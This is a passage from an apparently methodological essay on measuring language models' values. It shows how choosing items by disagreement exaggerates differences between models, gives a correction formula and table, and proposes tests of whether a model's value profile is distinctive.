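| Report a relative's minor tax fraud | 5 | 2 |
| Praise a bad meal to please the host | 2 | 5 |
| Miss a family dinner to finish a project | 3 | 6 |

The models correlate at 0.92 on the first four actions, −0.80 on the last four and 0.44 on all eight. A researcher who used only the first four could report that the models' values have converged, and one who used only the last four could report that they are opposed, without either making a calculation error. The correlation across all eight also depends on including equal numbers of easy and controversial actions.

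Removing the norm corrects for the obvious answers but not for selecting items on which the models disagree. Suppose two models' distinctive profiles have equal variances, a similarity of q, and deviations that follow a bell curve. If a researcher keeps only the items with the largest differences between the models, the variance of the difference grows by a factor c, while the variance of the sum stays the same. The similarity on the remaining items is then

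(1 + q − c(1 − q)) / (1 + q + c(1 − q))

The factor c is about 1.9 if the researcher keeps half of the items, 2.9 for a quarter and 4.4 for a tenth.

| Similarity on all items | Half kept | Quarter kept | Tenth kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.30 | −0.49 | −0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.02 | −0.19 |
| 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

Two models with nothing in common beyond the norm look strongly opposed on the tenth of items with the most disagreement, and two with a similarity of 0.5 look slightly opposed. The effect on a particular pair is weaker when a study selects items by disagreement across twelve models, because many items are selected for disagreement between other pairs.

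A researcher who needs controversial items can choose them using one group of models and test a different group, or at least choose them using one set of runs and measure the differences in another. New runs remove only the exaggeration that comes from noise. To remove the rest, the researcher has to report the same comparison on a random sample of the original items.

### Evidence for distinctive values

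A claim that a model has distinctive values is more convincing if the model's distinctive profile recurs in separate sets of items that differ in topic as well as wording. The data behind *Do LLMs Have Values?* would allow a similar check across contexts, since all 106 models answered every item in every context. The clinical study made a small check across versions by repeating its test with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose profile differed from GPT-5.2's by only 0.020, a fifth of the average divergence between models. Beneficence had a weight of almost 70% in both, although the newer model's usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in six of the 50 cases.

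A model's two profiles also have to match each other more closely than they match other models' profiles. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.87 between ten models' ratings of themselves on a values questionnaire and scores from GPT-4o, acting as a judge. But much of that correlation may come from the normative profile.

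A harder test is to predict choices that were not used to build the profile. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) has a suitable design, in which models first stated how much they favoured a value and then chose between an action that fits it and one that goes against it. A researcher could predict a model's choices on new items from the norm alone, then add the model's own distinctive profile, then swap that profile for another model's. If the norm predicts 80% of the choices, adding the model's own profile raises this to 84%, and using other models' profiles instead leaves it at 80%, the profile contains something specific to that model. The word-rating study described earlier made this kind of comparison, but not with value conflicts.

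Chandak and colleagues tested their method on 500 artificial respondents that chose according to known weights, and it recovered the weights well. This shows that the method works if the four values determine the choices. Fitting the weights to a real model's choices in 25 of the cases, then using them to predict its choices in the other 25, would show how far the four values determine that model's choices.

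The claim must also name a reference group. In the clinical study, Mistral Large gave autonomy a weight of 22%, above the 12 models' average of 16% but half the physicians' 44%. The claim must also date the reference group, because replacing a few of the models with newer versions would change the average even if Mistral Large gave the same answers.
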